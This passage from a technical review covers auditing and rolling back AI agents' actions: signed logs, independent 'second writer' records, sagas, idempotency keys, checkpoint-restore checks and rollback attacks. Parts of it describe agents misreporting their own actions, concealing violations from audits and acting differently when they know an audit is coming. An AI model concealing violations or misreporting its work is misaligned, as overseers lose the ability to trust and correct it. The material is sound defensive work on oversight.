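The proposition above implies that tx-23 alone contradicts the claim for all of March. The user may well have meant to send tx-23, but a click in the agent's own interface does not count as a grant.

The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it verifies. It records three external emails with attachments, but the gateway, a second writer, recorded four from the agent's account. An auditor with only the signed log would not have known about the fourth. That email looks like another violation because there is no grant for it on the server.

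But the policy covers only emails that the agent sent, and the gateway identifies the account, not the sender. The agent may have sent the email by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account, in which case the policy doesn't cover the email. An outside anchor, which this log lacked, could have shown whether somebody removed an entry later, but not whether a person sent the email. Zhao's remedy is to have the gateway record which client program sent each message. The accounts firm would have the same difficulty if a clerk and the agent shared a bank login, so it should give the agent its own.

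### How far to trust the second writer

Under this argument, the auditor trusts the second writer instead of the harness. The model assumes that the second writer is accurate, but real ones make mistakes. A gateway that logs a retried delivery twice records a fourth email that nobody sent, and a bank that combines several payments into one line makes an accurate log look wrong. In these cases, the auditor can tell from the mismatch that one of the two records is faulty, but not which one.

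The corollaries also state only necessary conditions. A firm with a second writer may still be unable to support its claim, because the agent may have acted by a route that the second writer does not cover. If the agent can reach a second bank account, the statement for the main account may match the log and still not show every payment.

A gateway that no action can bypass would close this gap. Suppose the bank accepts payment instructions from the firm only through the gateway, which alone holds the credentials. Every payment then leaves a record at the gateway, so nobody can add a hidden payment without changing the independent records, and the corollary on coverage no longer applies. If the gateway attributes each payment to the right sender and the auditor can match each of the agent's payments to an approval of the same amount and account, the claim is supported. The gateway could also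 check for the approval before it releases the money, which would prevent the violation as well as reveal it. However, "no action can bypass the gateway" is itself a claim about the system. Zhao lists the possibility that an action bypassed every recorded path among those that cannot be ruled out even when all the required records are present.

One gateway will rarely cover everything an agent does. Zhao proposes that standards ask each operator to name a second writer for every class of consequential action and to routinely check each record against the other. The second record should keep only the details that the decision rule needs, to limit the loss of privacy. The candidates for second writer vary widely for the accounts agent.

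| Action | Possible second writer | Does the firm control it? |
|---|---|---|
| Edits a configuration file | The file server's change log | Yes |
| Changes a supplier's bank details | The database's transaction log | Yes |
| Emails the supplier | The firm's mail gateway, or the supplier's mail server | The gateway yes, the supplier's server no |
| Pays an invoice | The bank | No |
| Deletes an old backup | The storage system's access log | Yes, unless another company hosts the storage |

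Outsiders have records of actions that affect them, but usually only the firm has records of changes made inside it. Zhao's independent writers are other teams in the same organisation. That is independent enough to guard against a faulty agent or harness, but not for an insurer who suspects the firm, because the firm's management can give orders to those teams too.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) compares audits of a purchasing agent by the agent itself, by a second agent in the firm's internal audit department, and by an outside firm. The internal auditor's agent repeats the matching of orders and invoices using the provider's logs, so it would miss anything those logs omit. The outside firm uses a different vendor's model and fixed matching rules, which would reliably catch a duplicate invoice with altered payee details. The paper does not test this comparison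 experimentally.

Zhao did not test the claim-checking method either. The paper outlines a suitable test, in which researchers would plant known violations in complete records, delete fields or whole records, re-sign the shortened log and count how often auditors reach the right verdict. Dai and colleagues provide some experimental support for the point about second writers. They found that a log kept outside the harness exposed omissions and fabrications that a hash chain over the harness's own log missed.

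### False entries

Assuming that the audited party never invents an action simplifies the proofs, but it is optimistic. A false log entry can describe an action that never happened, give the wrong amount, report that a payment failed when it went through, or name the wrong actor.

The three corollaries still hold without the assumption. Each relies on two possible situations that produce the same records, and both remain possible when the audited party has more freedom to lie. The proposition about contradiction becomes weaker, however. In tx-23, the gateway's record showed that someone had sent the email from the agent's account, and the agent's own entry showed that the agent had sent it. If entries can be false, that entry might have been written to cover for a person who sent the email, so the auditor needs the independent record itself to show who the sender was.

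The auditor can find payments that the harness omitted by looking for each payment on the bank statement in the log. Looking for each logged payment on the bank statement finds false entries for payments that never took place. Comparing the amount and account number in each matching pair finds entries that describe a real payment wrongly. None of these checks work if the action leaves no trace outside the log. For example, if the log contains the line "compared the new bank details with the supplier's contract", the auditor has no independent record to confirm that the agent did so.

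An unaltered log can contain false statements by the model. If the model writes that it reviewed a contract it never opened, the harness can store that claim exactly as written. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that conceal failures. Auditors should therefore treat tool calls and their results, which the harness observed, as better evidence than the model's own account of what it did.

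False attribution can be accidental. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, an AI agent mistakenly posted under another agent's name on a message board the agents used to coordinate. The agents then began to sign their messages, but the evaluation organisation METR found an agent that had acted on a signature without checking it.

### Why more audits can produce better concealment

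The chance of an omission can depend on the audit itself, because an agent or firm that expects an inspection may put more effort into hiding things. The economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden model this in an October 2026 working paper, *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* that in their model, a provider sets an agent's objective and chooses when to inspect. The agent can take an authorised or unauthorised path, and can spend effort making an unauthorised action harder to detect. More inspection deters some agents from breaking the rules but gives those that still do a stronger reason to hide it.

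Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent loses 100 points if an audit exposes a violation. An audit exposes an unconcealed violation 80 percent of the time. The agent can reduce that to 20 percent by concealing the violation, which takes effort equivalent to losing 6 points.

| | Audits cover 5% of actions | Audits cover 20% of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without concealment | 4 points | 16 points |
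| Expected loss with concealment, including the effort | 7 points | 10 points |
| Better choice for a violator | Do not conceal | Conceal |
| Share of violations exposed | 4% | 4% |

An agent that stands to gain 8 points from a violation commits it at the lower audit rate but not at the higher one, so the extra audits deter it. An agent that stands to gain 30 points commits the violation at both rates, and at the higher rate it also conceals it. The provider audits four times as often but still exposes 4 percent of that agent's violations. Because each audit of a violation is now much less likely to find anything, a careless reader of the statistics could think the agent is behaving better.

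Nordqvist reports three conditions under which infrequent random audits deter every type of agent in the model: the evidence must survive attempts to conceal it, the agent must not know before it acts whether an audit is coming, and the provider must be able to set strong enough penalties. In the example, if concealment had no effect, auditing 5 percent of actions with a penalty of 1,000 points would create an expected loss of 40 points, which would deter even the agent that stood to gain 30. But if that agent could erase all the evidence with 6 points' worth of effort, it would come out 24 points ahead whatever the penalty. Keeping a record that the agent cannot reach, such as the bank's, therefore helps the penalties deter it.

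Other models support this point. *Audit Evasion* examines organisations that discover a harmful problem and work to hide it from auditors instead of fixing it. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) models the July 2026 attack by AI agents on the software platform Hugging Face. It finds that a more credible check on where results came from strengthens the incentive to tamper with the evidence. It also considers planting false data that exposes any intruder who uses it, so that agents expect a higher risk of detection.

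Gans and Holden's prediction about agents that weigh gains against penalties is theoretical, and they did not test it on a deployed system. Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026) partly tested the condition that audits stay unpredictable. In *Blindfold*, they simulated an agent that always knew whether an audit was coming. The agent attempted a violation in 79.2 percent of 500 episodes, but audits of about a fifth of the episodes found no attempts. The effect was much smaller with a real model, GPT-4.1 mini, and appeared only when a planted instruction told the model to look for a visible audit notice. The researchers did not establish that a real model would look for signs of an audit without being told to.

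## Which actions can be undone

Even if the bank statement confirms the accounts agent's log and everyone agrees on what happened, a forger's account number is still in the firm's database, a misleading email is still in the supplier's mailbox, and 4,200 euros are still in the wrong account. An accurate log helps the firm list what needs repair, but the conditions for undoing each action are different.

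### The agent's context and the outside world

The harness can always cut the agent's context back to an earlier point, but the state of the outside world (W in *Revisable by Design*) is harder to restore.

Restoring only the agent's context can make things worse. If the harness cuts the context back to just after entry 2, the agent has no trace of the email or the payment but still has instructions to pay the invoice, so it may well pay again.

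### Four classes of action

The paper sorts actions by their effect on W. In the formulas below, exec(a) is the effect of action a, id is an operation that changes nothing, and ∘ means "after", so the effect on the right happens first.

| Class | Condition | The paper's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent (I) | The action does not change W; formally, exec(a) ∘ exec(a) ≡ exec(a) | Reading a file, querying a database |
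| Reversible (R) | An inverse a⁻¹ exists such that exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id | Creating a file, setting a flag |
| Compensable (K) | No exact inverse exists, but a further action leaves W in a state acceptable under the new instructions | Sending an email, then a correction; booking a ticket, then cancelling for a fee |
| Irreversible (X) | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | A settled payment; deleting the only copy of some data |

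The formula for the idempotent class admits actions that its description excludes. Entry 2 changes the database, but it satisfies the formula because setting the supplier's account number to a given value twice has the same effect as setting it once. The description matters more for rollback, because an action that changed something needs undoing even if repeating it would have no further effect.

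Doing a reversible action a and then its inverse a⁻¹ leaves the state unchanged. The inverse of entry 2, for example, writes the saved account number back. But a clerk may make another change, b, before the undo. The undo should then leave only the clerk's change in place, so that exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(b) ∘ exec(a) ≡ exec(b). This holds if the clerk corrected the supplier's postal address, because the two changes affect different fields. If the clerk had already replaced the forged account number with a new one that the supplier confirmed by phone, the inverse would overwrite the right number with an outdated one. A safe undo therefore first checks that the row still has the version number it had just after the agent's change.

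*Revisable by Design* uses these definitions to derive what it takes to change course after an action that conflicts with new instructions. Undoing an idempotent action takes no work, undoing a reversible one takes as much work as its inverse, and a compensable one carries a penalty that no algorithm can avoid. After an irreversible action, nobody can fully satisfy the new instructions. The proof only restates the definitions, but the result is useful in practice because it shows that better tools, put in place beforehand, can reduce the work or penalty, while a better model cannot reduce either after the action. If the payment tool held every payment for an hour before sending it, the firm could cancel entry 4 during that hour. If the storage system moved deleted backups to a bin for 30 days, entry 5 would be reversible during that time.

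The paper also defines a reversibility ratio, the share of an agent's available tools that are idempotent or reversible. It claims that a run of n actions should include at least (1 − ratio) × n actions with unavoidable costs. That follows only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent with one tool for reading invoices and one for paying them has a ratio of 0.5, so the formula predicts at least 50 such actions in a run of 100. If the agent reads 99 times and pays once, there is only one. The ratio doesn't account for how often the agent uses each tool, so it is a poor guide to how much of a given run the firm can reverse.

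### The five accounts actions

| Entry | What undoing it requires | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Edits a configuration file | A saved copy of the old file, and no later edits by anyone else | Anything that programs did under the new settings |
| 2. Changes the bank details | The old number, and no later write to the same row | Payments that used the wrong number |
| 3. Emails the supplier | Nothing can undo it; the firm can only send a correction | The original email, which the supplier may have acted on |
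| 4. Pays 4,200 euros | A refund that the payee agrees to make | Two transactions on the statement, and possibly fees |
| 5. Deletes an old backup | Another copy | Nothing, if the copy is complete |

The same tool call can be compensable or irreversible depending on who receives it, so a permanent label on the tool will sometimes be wrong. *Revisable by Design* treats an email as compensable and a settled payment as irreversible, but many firms would say the opposite. An honest supplier will usually return a duplicate payment, while no correction can make a reader forget a confidential attachment. In the accounts case, the money went to a forger, who is unlikely to return it.

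*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this by checking the current state before an agent acts. A person first annotates each tool with how to reverse it and a confidence weight w between 0 and 1. An action with an exact inverse scores w. If the inverse works only under a stated condition, the action scores w if the condition currently holds and 0 otherwise. An action that can only be compensated for scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss might be a cancellation fee. Actions that irreversibly consume something or have an external side effect score 0. A sequence of actions scores the same as its weakest step, and the evaluated version blocks anything below 0.80.

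With invented weights, restoring the bank details might score 0.95 as long as nobody else has written to the row. A refund with a weight of 0.9 and a loss of 0.3 would score 0.63, and the email would score 0. The system would let the agent change the bank details but stop it from paying or writing to anyone. An accounts agent under those rules would be little use, so a firm would probably prefer to have a person confirm such actions, which the design also allows. The score is only a forecast, because a clerk can edit the row an hour after the agent acts. Kang and colleagues therefore describe the proposed inverse sequence as a hypothesis that people can inspect, and do not claim that recovery will succeed.

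### Compensation and sagas

Database researchers studied compensation long before AI agents existed. A database transaction is a group of changes that the database applies completely or not at all. Transactions that run for hours hold on to resources and delay shorter ones. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of shorter ones, called a saga, and letting other users' work run in between. The database system guarantees that either all the transactions in a saga finish or compensating transactions amend the part that ran.

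A successful saga runs its steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ in order. If the step after Tⱼ fails, the saga compensates for the completed steps in reverse order by running Cⱼ, …, C₁, where Cᵢ compensates for Tᵢ. In the accounts case, the firm should request the refund before restoring the old bank details, while its database still holds the account that received the money. If it restored the details first, an automated refund request could go to the real supplier, who never received the payment.

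The order of undoing also matters when two actions change the same value. Suppose an agent raises a credit limit from 1,000 to 2,000 euros and then to 3,000. Undoing the later change first returns the limit to 2,000 and then to the original 1,000. Undoing the earlier change first sets it to 1,000 and then to 2,000, which is wrong. The rollback algorithm printed in *Revisable by Design* undoes actions in their original order, so it would leave the limit at 2,000.

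The algorithm also may not roll back far enough. To avoid discarding good work, it finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions and rolls back to just before it. If the firm tells the agent that the letter was forged, the first such conflict is the email in entry 3. The algorithm skips entry 2 because changing a database row is reversible, so the forged number stays in the database unless the agent's new plan corrects it. The paper's proof that this rollback point is optimal assumes that only compensable and irreversible actions determine whether past work fits the new instructions.

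Others can see and use a saga's intermediate results. arc42's *saga pattern*, an entry in a software-architecture reference, notes that audit records and intermediate states others have already observed remain after compensation. Suppose the agent changes the bank details at 14:02 and the firm restores them at 14:20. If a separate payment program ran at 14:10, it may have sent another 900 euros to the forger. The agent's saga has no compensation for that payment because another program made it. The firm could reduce this risk by marking new bank details as provisional until the saga ends and having the payment program skip provisional accounts.

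A compensation can also fail. If the bank's refund service is temporarily down, the system can retry, as long as repeating the request cannot produce two refunds. If the forger has emptied the account, retrying will not help, and the saga remains neither complete nor compensated. Garcia-Molina and Salem's guarantee is realistic inside a database, where the designer controls both the steps and their compensations. A refund depends on someone outside the system, so a firm also needs a rule for handing a failed compensation to a person, along with a record of which steps it has already reversed.

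Designers can plan for this by identifying the step after which the process cannot be reversed, which arc42 calls the pivot. Steps before the pivot need compensations, and steps after it should be ones the system can retry until they succeed. For the accounts agent, the payment is the natural pivot. The agent should therefore confirm the new bank details and get the manager's approval before paying, email the supplier afterwards, and delete the old backup last. With this order, the firm could reverse everything the agent had done if it discovered the forgery before the payment.

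Some agent systems already use the pattern. SagaLLM, for example, generates compensating actions when it constructs a workflow and runs them in reverse order if the workflow fails. Preparing them in advance ensures that the system saves the necessary information, but a language model may make mistakes in writing them, and the firm may not discover those mistakes until it needs the refund.

### Why a restored agent may pay twice

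Suppose the harness saves a snapshot of the agent's session at 14:05, the agent pays the invoice at 14:06, and the harness crashes at 14:07. It restarts from the snapshot, which shows the invoice as unpaid. The agent follows its instructions and pays again, so the firm has now sent 8,400 euros.

Researchers who study rollback recovery call this the output-commit problem. A group of computers can return to an earlier state together, but a bank, printer or customer outside the group can't. The usual rule is that before a system releases any output, it must save enough information that it never has to resume from a state from before that output. The harness would write "about to pay this invoice" to storage that the restore does not touch before contacting the bank.

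The harness can still crash after writing the note but before receiving the bank's reply. The note then shows only that the invoice may have been paid. Sending the request again could pay it twice, while giving up could leave it unpaid. Saving more data at the firm would not resolve this, because only the bank's records can show whether the first request arrived. The harness has to either check with the bank or ensure that a repeated request cannot cause a second payment.

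An idempotency key does the latter:

1. The caller attaches a unique string, the key, to its request.
2. The bank makes the payment and stores the key with the result.
3. If another request arrives with the same key, the bank returns the stored result and moves no money.

Here exec(a) ∘ exec(a) ≡ exec(a) has its ordinary meaning, that two requests have the effect of one. The method works only if the retry carries the original key. A conventional program can save the key before the first attempt or recompute it in the same way. If a language model writes the key as an argument in its tool call, the restore removes it from the context. The model might use the reference 7F3A as the key the first time and C91B the second. The bank would then find no match and make a new payment. Its statement would show two valid payments with different references, and nothing would mark the second as a retry.

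Models usually choose their words partly at random, but turning the randomness off does not solve the problem. Rounding differences in graphics processors can still change the text between runs, according to *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026). *ACRFence* introduced the term "semantic rollback attack" for exploits of this kind.

Letting the harness compute the key from the request does not help if the request includes text that the model rewrites. "Invoice 0417" and "Payment of invoice 0417" describe the same payment but have unrelated hashes. Hashing only the supplier, invoice number and amount would cause a different problem if the firm had agreed to pay the invoice in two instalments of 2,100 euros, because the bank would treat the second instalment as a repeat and ignore it. It is safer for the harness to create one key for each payment that the task calls for and keep it outside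 the snapshot, though someone still has to define what counts as the same payment.

A harness can also keep the results of completed actions and return them to the restored agent. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes a system called Crab that does this. If the accounts agent tried to pay again, it would get the receipt for the first payment, and the bank would receive no second request. This protects recipients that don't support idempotency keys, such as the supplier's mail server. But the system still has to recognise when a reworded request refers to an action it has already carried out.

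### Checking a restore before it happens

*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that decides whether an agent can safely continue after one of these four operations. In the paper, a checkpoint saves the current execution, a fork splits it into alternatives, a restore returns to a saved execution, and a merge combines branches. The paper assumes a trusted runtime, a component that handles every tool call and keeps an execution record that the agent cannot alter.

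In the paper's main example, an agent buys one laptop for a school. It saves its state, obtains a one-time approval, chooses supplier R and authorizes the payment. It then restores the saved state to compare supplier L and tries to merge the result into the current execution. The restored workspace has no record of the approval or the payment. A runtime that checked only the workspace could request a second approval or continue with L after the agent had authorized the payment to R.

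The check takes the execution record and the requested operation and returns one of three answers. It reports the request as invalid if it doesn't fit the record, such as when it names a saved state that doesn't exist. It rejects the request if no set of rules could make it safe, and returns a proof that another program can verify. Otherwise it accepts the request and returns the largest set of safe call orders, which contains every other safe set, so the runtime blocks no more than necessary. Safe means that the agent never takes an action the policy forbids and every result the task still requires remains achievable. Dropping supplier L from the plan without the school's permission would therefore be unsafe, even if every remaining call obeyed the purchasing rules.

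A smaller example from the paper shows how the algorithm works. A software team must be able to make either a normal release, with approval before deployment, or an emergency release, with deployment before a report. Each plan is safe alone. To combine them, the algorithm lists both permitted orders and looks for points at which one of the plans would become impossible:

1. In the emergency order, deployment comes first. At that point a normal release is still possible in principle, but it could finish only with approval after deployment, which the policy forbids. The algorithm removes the emergency order.
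2. An emergency release now has no permitted order at all, although the task still requires it to be possible at the start. The algorithm removes the normal order too.
3. No orders remain, so the algorithm rejects the combination.

If the team registered the choice between the two kinds of release as a separate first step, deployment would no longer leave both options open, and this conflict would disappear.

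To prevent a second payment, the runtime records which calls refer to the same action. If a restored call refers to a payment already authorized, the runtime reuses the earlier authorization and its result. The runtime converts each request into a standard form before matching it. For the accounts agent, that form would have to leave out the reference number, which may change, but keep the amount and the receiving account.

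Zheng and colleagues prove that an exact check needs four kinds of information:

- the structure of the task and the results it still requires
- which calls refer to the same action
- earlier authorizations and the progress of each call
- which rules apply to a call that overlaps the operation

For each kind of information, two situations can look identical without it but need opposite answers. Suppose the record contains one authorized payment and one restored payment call, and the policy allows only one payment. If both refer to the same invoice, the runtime can reuse the authorization. If they refer to different invoices, the restored call needs a second authorization, which the policy forbids. The runtime cannot distinguish these cases from a list of calls and authorizations that omits the links between them. If any tool call goes through after the check, the answer may no longer be valid,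 so the runtime has to check again before it applies the new rules.

The researchers verified part of the theory in Lean, a program that mechanically checks each step of a proof. The Lean proofs cover a finite version of the theory in which each result has a fixed order of calls. They show that the checker accepts exactly when a safe set exists, that it handles all six forms of Fork, Restore and Merge correctly, and that safety survives any finite sequence of later calls. Three parts exist only on paper: the extension to partially ordered calls, the proof that all four kinds of information are necessary, and the proof that the runtime behaves like an idealised version of itself.

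In the researchers' measurements, accepting an operation took 0.11 to 53.47 milliseconds for tasks with 2 to 128 possible results. Tasks whose calls can run in any order are harder, because the algorithm lists every order. Six such calls have 720 orders, and ten have more than 3.6 million. The task description must also allow only finitely many sequences of tool calls, so the registration check rejects a loop that could call a tool any number of times before finishing. The method therefore suits a fixed purchasing procedure better than an agent that decides as it goes which tools to use and how often, although authorized parties can register further steps later.

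The check does not reverse external effects. For actions outside the runtime, the researchers assume that the remote service either handles repeated requests safely or can report whether it completed a request. They also assume that no tool call bypasses the runtime. If the accounts agent could log in to the bank's website through a browser that the runtime does not control, a payment made there would have no authorization record. The check could then accept a restore, and the agent could pay the same invoice again.

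## Recording a rollback without losing the log

A harness can check whether a restore is safe only if it still has a record of what the agent did beforehand. The harness therefore has to write that record in the right order, and the operator has to store the record where the restore cannot overwrite it.

### Intention, action, outcome

If the harness pays the invoice before writing entry 4, a crash between the two steps leaves a payment with no entry, and the log still passes verification. Zhang's logging system has this weakness for commands, because the agent runs each command itself and then submits the result for recording.

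Under the output-commit rule, the harness instead saves its intention before it contacts the bank, then saves the outcome when the bank replies. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from Meta that uses this order. Separate safety checks vote on each intention, and the agent acts only once the intention and enough votes are in the log. The timing of a crash determines what an investigator can conclude afterwards.

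| When the harness crashes | What the log contains | What an investigator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Before it writes the intention | Nothing | The harness had not started the action |
| After the intention, before the action | The intention | The action may or may not have happened |
| After the action, before the outcome | The intention | The action may or may not have happened |
| After it writes the outcome | The intention and the outcome | The tool reported this result to the harness |

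When the log contains an intention without an outcome, the insurer at least knows which payment to ask the bank about. If the harness had paid before logging the intention, the insurer would have to compare the whole bank statement with the log to find a missing entry. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent runtime from Amazon that also stores each intention first and leaves the same uncertainty after a crash.

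Writing the intention first also helps against a dishonest operator. If the witness stores an anchor that covers the intention before the harness contacts the bank, the firm cannot later delete the entry unnoticed. Waiting for the witness delays each payment, so the firm would probably wait only before actions it cannot reverse.

Databases have long logged each change before making it. The log records have a fixed format, so after a crash the database can use them to redo or undo changes. Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that an agent's action may be an arbitrary program with no such format. Their agent recovers by reading its log, writing small programs to find out how far the interrupted action got, and then finishing the action or compensating for it. In one test, an agent that was computing file checksums resumed without repeating any work. But repeating a checksum does no harm,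 so the test is little evidence of how the method would handle payments. This is not structural rollback, because the model does the repair, and the researchers say that it is difficult to guarantee a clean state this way.

### What an entry must contain

To support undoing an action, a log entry needs more fields than the time, tool, arguments and result. The table shows these extra fields for two of the accounts agent's actions, with invented version numbers.

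| Field | Entry 2: bank details | Entry 4: payment |
|---|---|---|
| Digest (hash) of the earlier state | Hash of the supplier's row at version 17 | None, because the firm does not hold the bank's records |
| Reference to a saved copy | Version 17 of the row, or the 9 a.m. snapshot | None |
| Inverse operation | Write version 17 back if the row is still at version 18 | None; the compensation is a refund request |
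| Idempotency key | One for the database write | One for the payment and another for any refund |
| Reversibility class | Reversible | Compensable, if the payee cooperates |

The harness has to record the digest and the reference with the intention, because the action overwrites the earlier state. It can add the new version number with the outcome.

Nobody can recover an account number from its digest as they could from the saved copy, but the digest shows whether a restored row is the right one. If the harness finds only an intention for entry 2 after a crash, it can hash the current row and compare the result with the earlier digest. If they match, the row has its old contents, so the change either never happened or somebody has already reversed it. The payment has no equivalent check.

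A reference to a saved copy is useful only while the copy exists and only if it covers the right data. *AgentRewind* (2026) writes one record for each model call and each tool call, containing an identifier, the result and a hash of the input. To restore an earlier point, it returns the recorded results without calling the tools again and restores the files from a saved version named in the record. It restores only the file paths it tracks, so changes the agent made elsewhere on the disk remain.

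Keeping old values in the log creates a privacy problem because the log would accumulate every supplier's past account numbers. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) recommends keeping digests and opaque identifiers in the audit record by default and encrypting detailed receipts. The accounts firm could keep version 17 in an encrypted store and only its digest and reference in the log.

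Few systems record any of this. In *Always-On Agents*, only 27 of the 435 works surveyed offered any rollback mechanism.

### A shortened log that still verifies

Suppose the firm's storage system takes a snapshot of the disk just after entry 2. That evening, an administrator restores the snapshot to recover the backup that the agent deleted in entry 5. This brings back the backup, but it also returns the log, which is on the same disk, to its first two entries. The hash h₂ is correct and the harness's signature on it is valid, but the log no longer records the email, the payment or the deletion.

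Nobody has forged anything, and the administrator may not know that the log has changed. The insurer can detect the loss only because the supplier's auditor holds an anchor that covers five entries. If the last anchor had covered two entries, the shortened log would match it.

The damage also becomes harder to spot if the harness continues from the restored log and writes new entries 3, 4 and 5. The count is five again, so a witness that compared only counts would miss the change. A witness that compared hashes would catch it, because the latest hash differs from the one in the anchor. But the firm has now signed two different five-entry histories, as it would have if it were showing different logs to its insurer and its supplier. It may have trouble proving that the cause was a careless restore.

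The reference implementation of *memorywire* (2026), a proposed standard format for operations on agents' memory, stores its audit table in the same database file as the data. The code only adds rows to the table, but anyone who can write to the file can delete them. The planned improvements include a hash chain and regular exports to storage that does not allow overwriting. The chain would expose an edited row, but not someone restoring last week's copy of the file, because that copy contains a valid chain. Someone could detect the restoration by comparing the file with the exports.

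The log therefore has to be kept outside the snapshot, and the rollback has to add to it. When the firm restores the bank details, the harness first writes entry 6, which records the intention to return the supplier's row to version 17, the reason, and the name of the person who asked. It then restores the row and writes entry 7, which records the new version number and a digest that matches version 17. The log has grown from five entries to seven and is still consistent with the auditor's anchor.

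Eisenach and colleagues built a runtime that rewinds an agent by appending a marker to the log and restoring the changed files from a separate undo journal. The runtime then rebuilds the model's context from the log, leaving out everything between the chosen point and the marker. An auditor can still read the omitted steps. The researchers also proved in Lean that the runtime can undo a file edit recorded in the journal and restore the exact bytes it replaced. The proof does not cover web requests or anything else that has left the machine. It assumes that Git, the version-control system that stores the journal, returns the same bytes it was given.

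Separating the log from the data makes it harder to keep them consistent. If both are in one database, a single transaction can write the new bank details and the log entry together, so neither can exist without the other. With separate storage, a crash can leave an intention in the log but the row unchanged, or a rollback half finished. When the harness restarts, it can use the digests to find out which happened. A firm could also write the entry in the same transaction as the data and immediately copy it to outside storage, accepting that a crash before the copy leaves a short gap.

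### Old snapshots with valid signatures

Keeping the log safe does not ensure that the restored data is what the administrator requested. Suppose the firm signs a snapshot every night, and last month's snapshot still contains the login of a clerk it has since dismissed. An administrator requests last night's snapshot, but someone who controls the storage supplies last month's. In this rollback attack, the signature is valid because the firm did sign the old snapshot.

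An administrator who checked the date inside the snapshot would notice a rollback. Software that loads its saved state automatically after a restart can't rely on that date alone, because it has no expected date to compare it with. It needs a source outside the storage that identifies the latest version.

A monotonic counter, a number in protected hardware that can go up but never down, lets the system detect an old state. When the system saves its state, it signs the state's hash together with the next counter value, then advances the counter. When it loads a state, it compares the signed value with the counter. If last month's snapshot carries the value 30 and the counter stands at 41, the system rejects the snapshot. If the harness signs the log's latest hash in the same way, the system also rejects the two-entry log.

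Chun, Maniatis and colleagues (2007), in *Attested Append-Only Memory*, proposed a small trusted component that keeps a log itself. Other software can append a value, look up an earlier one, ask for the last one, or tell the component to forget the oldest ones, but it has no operation for replacing a value. The component computes a running hash much like the one in a hash chain,

dₙ = H(n, xₙ, dₙ₋₁)

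where xₙ is the value at position n and d₀ is zero. Suppose the harness appends the hash of every log entry to this component. The insurer can then check the end of the firm's log as follows:

1. The insurer sends the component a random number that it has not used before.
2. The component returns the position and running hash of its last value, signed together with the random number.
3. The insurer recomputes the running hash from the firm's log file and compares the two.

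If the firm presents the two-entry log, the component's answer will still show five entries. The random number prevents the firm from replaying an answer saved when the log had only two. Unlike an anchor, this check leaves no exposed interval, as long as the harness appends each entry before acting. The insurer must know in advance which component and which of its logs the firm uses, because a firm with two components could keep two histories.

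### What the hardware has to guarantee

The strength of the guarantee depends on where the component runs. Chun and colleagues describe five options: a separate service from a trusted provider, an isolated program on the same machine, a separate virtual machine, the software that manages the virtual machines, and dedicated hardware. All five help against an intruder who takes over the firm's application, but only the separate service and the dedicated hardware help against a dishonest operator, who controls everything else on the machine. The service is much like a witness, and everyone who relies on it needs a network connection to it. With hardware, the insurer must trust the manufacturer and accept that a very expensive physical attack might succeed. The researchers measured a software version, so their speed figures do not show how the hardware would perform.

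Monotonic counters are also often unavailable. Burke and colleagues note that early versions of SGX, Intel's technology for isolating a program from the rest of the machine, included them, but that most recent equivalents from Intel and AMD do not. A system on those processors needs a separate security chip, a hardened device for storing keys, or an online counter service. The insurer then has to trust that the counter cannot be reset, that the processor isolates the program, and that the hardware correctly reports which program is running.

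### Telling a repair from an attack

A system that rejects every old state also rejects a legitimate restore. Burke and colleagues designed REBOUND to solve this problem. Every change of state passes through a reference monitor, a small trusted program that runs in isolated memory and checks each request against the rules. The monitor maintains three append-only Merkle trees, for the versions of each object, the named snapshots and the audit log. It combines their roots into one hash,

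R = H(versions, snapshots, log)

and the hardware signs R together with the counter value.

Suppose the supplier's correct bank details were saved at counter value 41 and the forged ones at 42. An authorised rollback goes like this:

1. The monitor logs the request, with the person who made it and the reason.
2. It checks that the rules permit the rollback, that version 41 is in the tree under the current R, and that nobody has marked that version as ineligible.
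3. It adds a new version that has the contents of version 41 and a pointer back to it.
4. It logs the completion, computes a new R, has the hardware sign it with the value 43, and advances the counter to 43.

An attacker who copies the old disk back would put the same account number in the database, but the signed value would be 41 while the counter stood at 43. The monitor uses the counter and the log to distinguish this attack from a legitimate rollback, in which REBOUND creates a new state with the old contents.

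Signing the three trees together also stops an attacker from passing off an old list of snapshots as current. In an ordinary system, the old list would have its own valid signature, so the administrator could unknowingly choose an outdated version. REBOUND checks the list against the current R, so an old list fails. The firm can also mark version 42 as ineligible, which stops anyone from later restoring the forged number. This marker, called a tombstone, remains in the tree even if the firm deletes the data.

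An attacker who controls the machine could crash it repeatedly during a rollback, hoping the system will accept a half-finished state prepared for the next counter value. Such a state might point to an old version before the monitor has looked for a tombstone. After any crash, the monitor therefore advances the counter by two, so that nothing prepared for the skipped value can match. If the storage then returns several possible states, an administrator must choose among them, and the researchers leave the rules for that choice to future work.

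The REBOUND paper measures speed and argues for security informally, without staging attacks. In the tests, REBOUND protected the releases of three programs in GitLab, a platform that builds and deploys software. A rollback took about 20 seconds, of which REBOUND added less than one. Building and deploying the largest program, the SQLite database, took about 230 seconds with REBOUND, compared with 220 without it.

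In the REBOUND paper's tests, every operation took 0.5 to 1 second per object after about 100 releases of 25 objects each. The researchers say these times can be multiplied for larger sets, so rolling back all 25 objects would take roughly 12 to 25 seconds. An earlier system without rollback took about 40 milliseconds to update an object, and the researchers attribute much of the difference to the software library they used for the trees. The current version would suit a firm that occasionally restores a configuration, but it could not separately record each action of an agent that takes 300 actions a minute, or one every fifth of a second.

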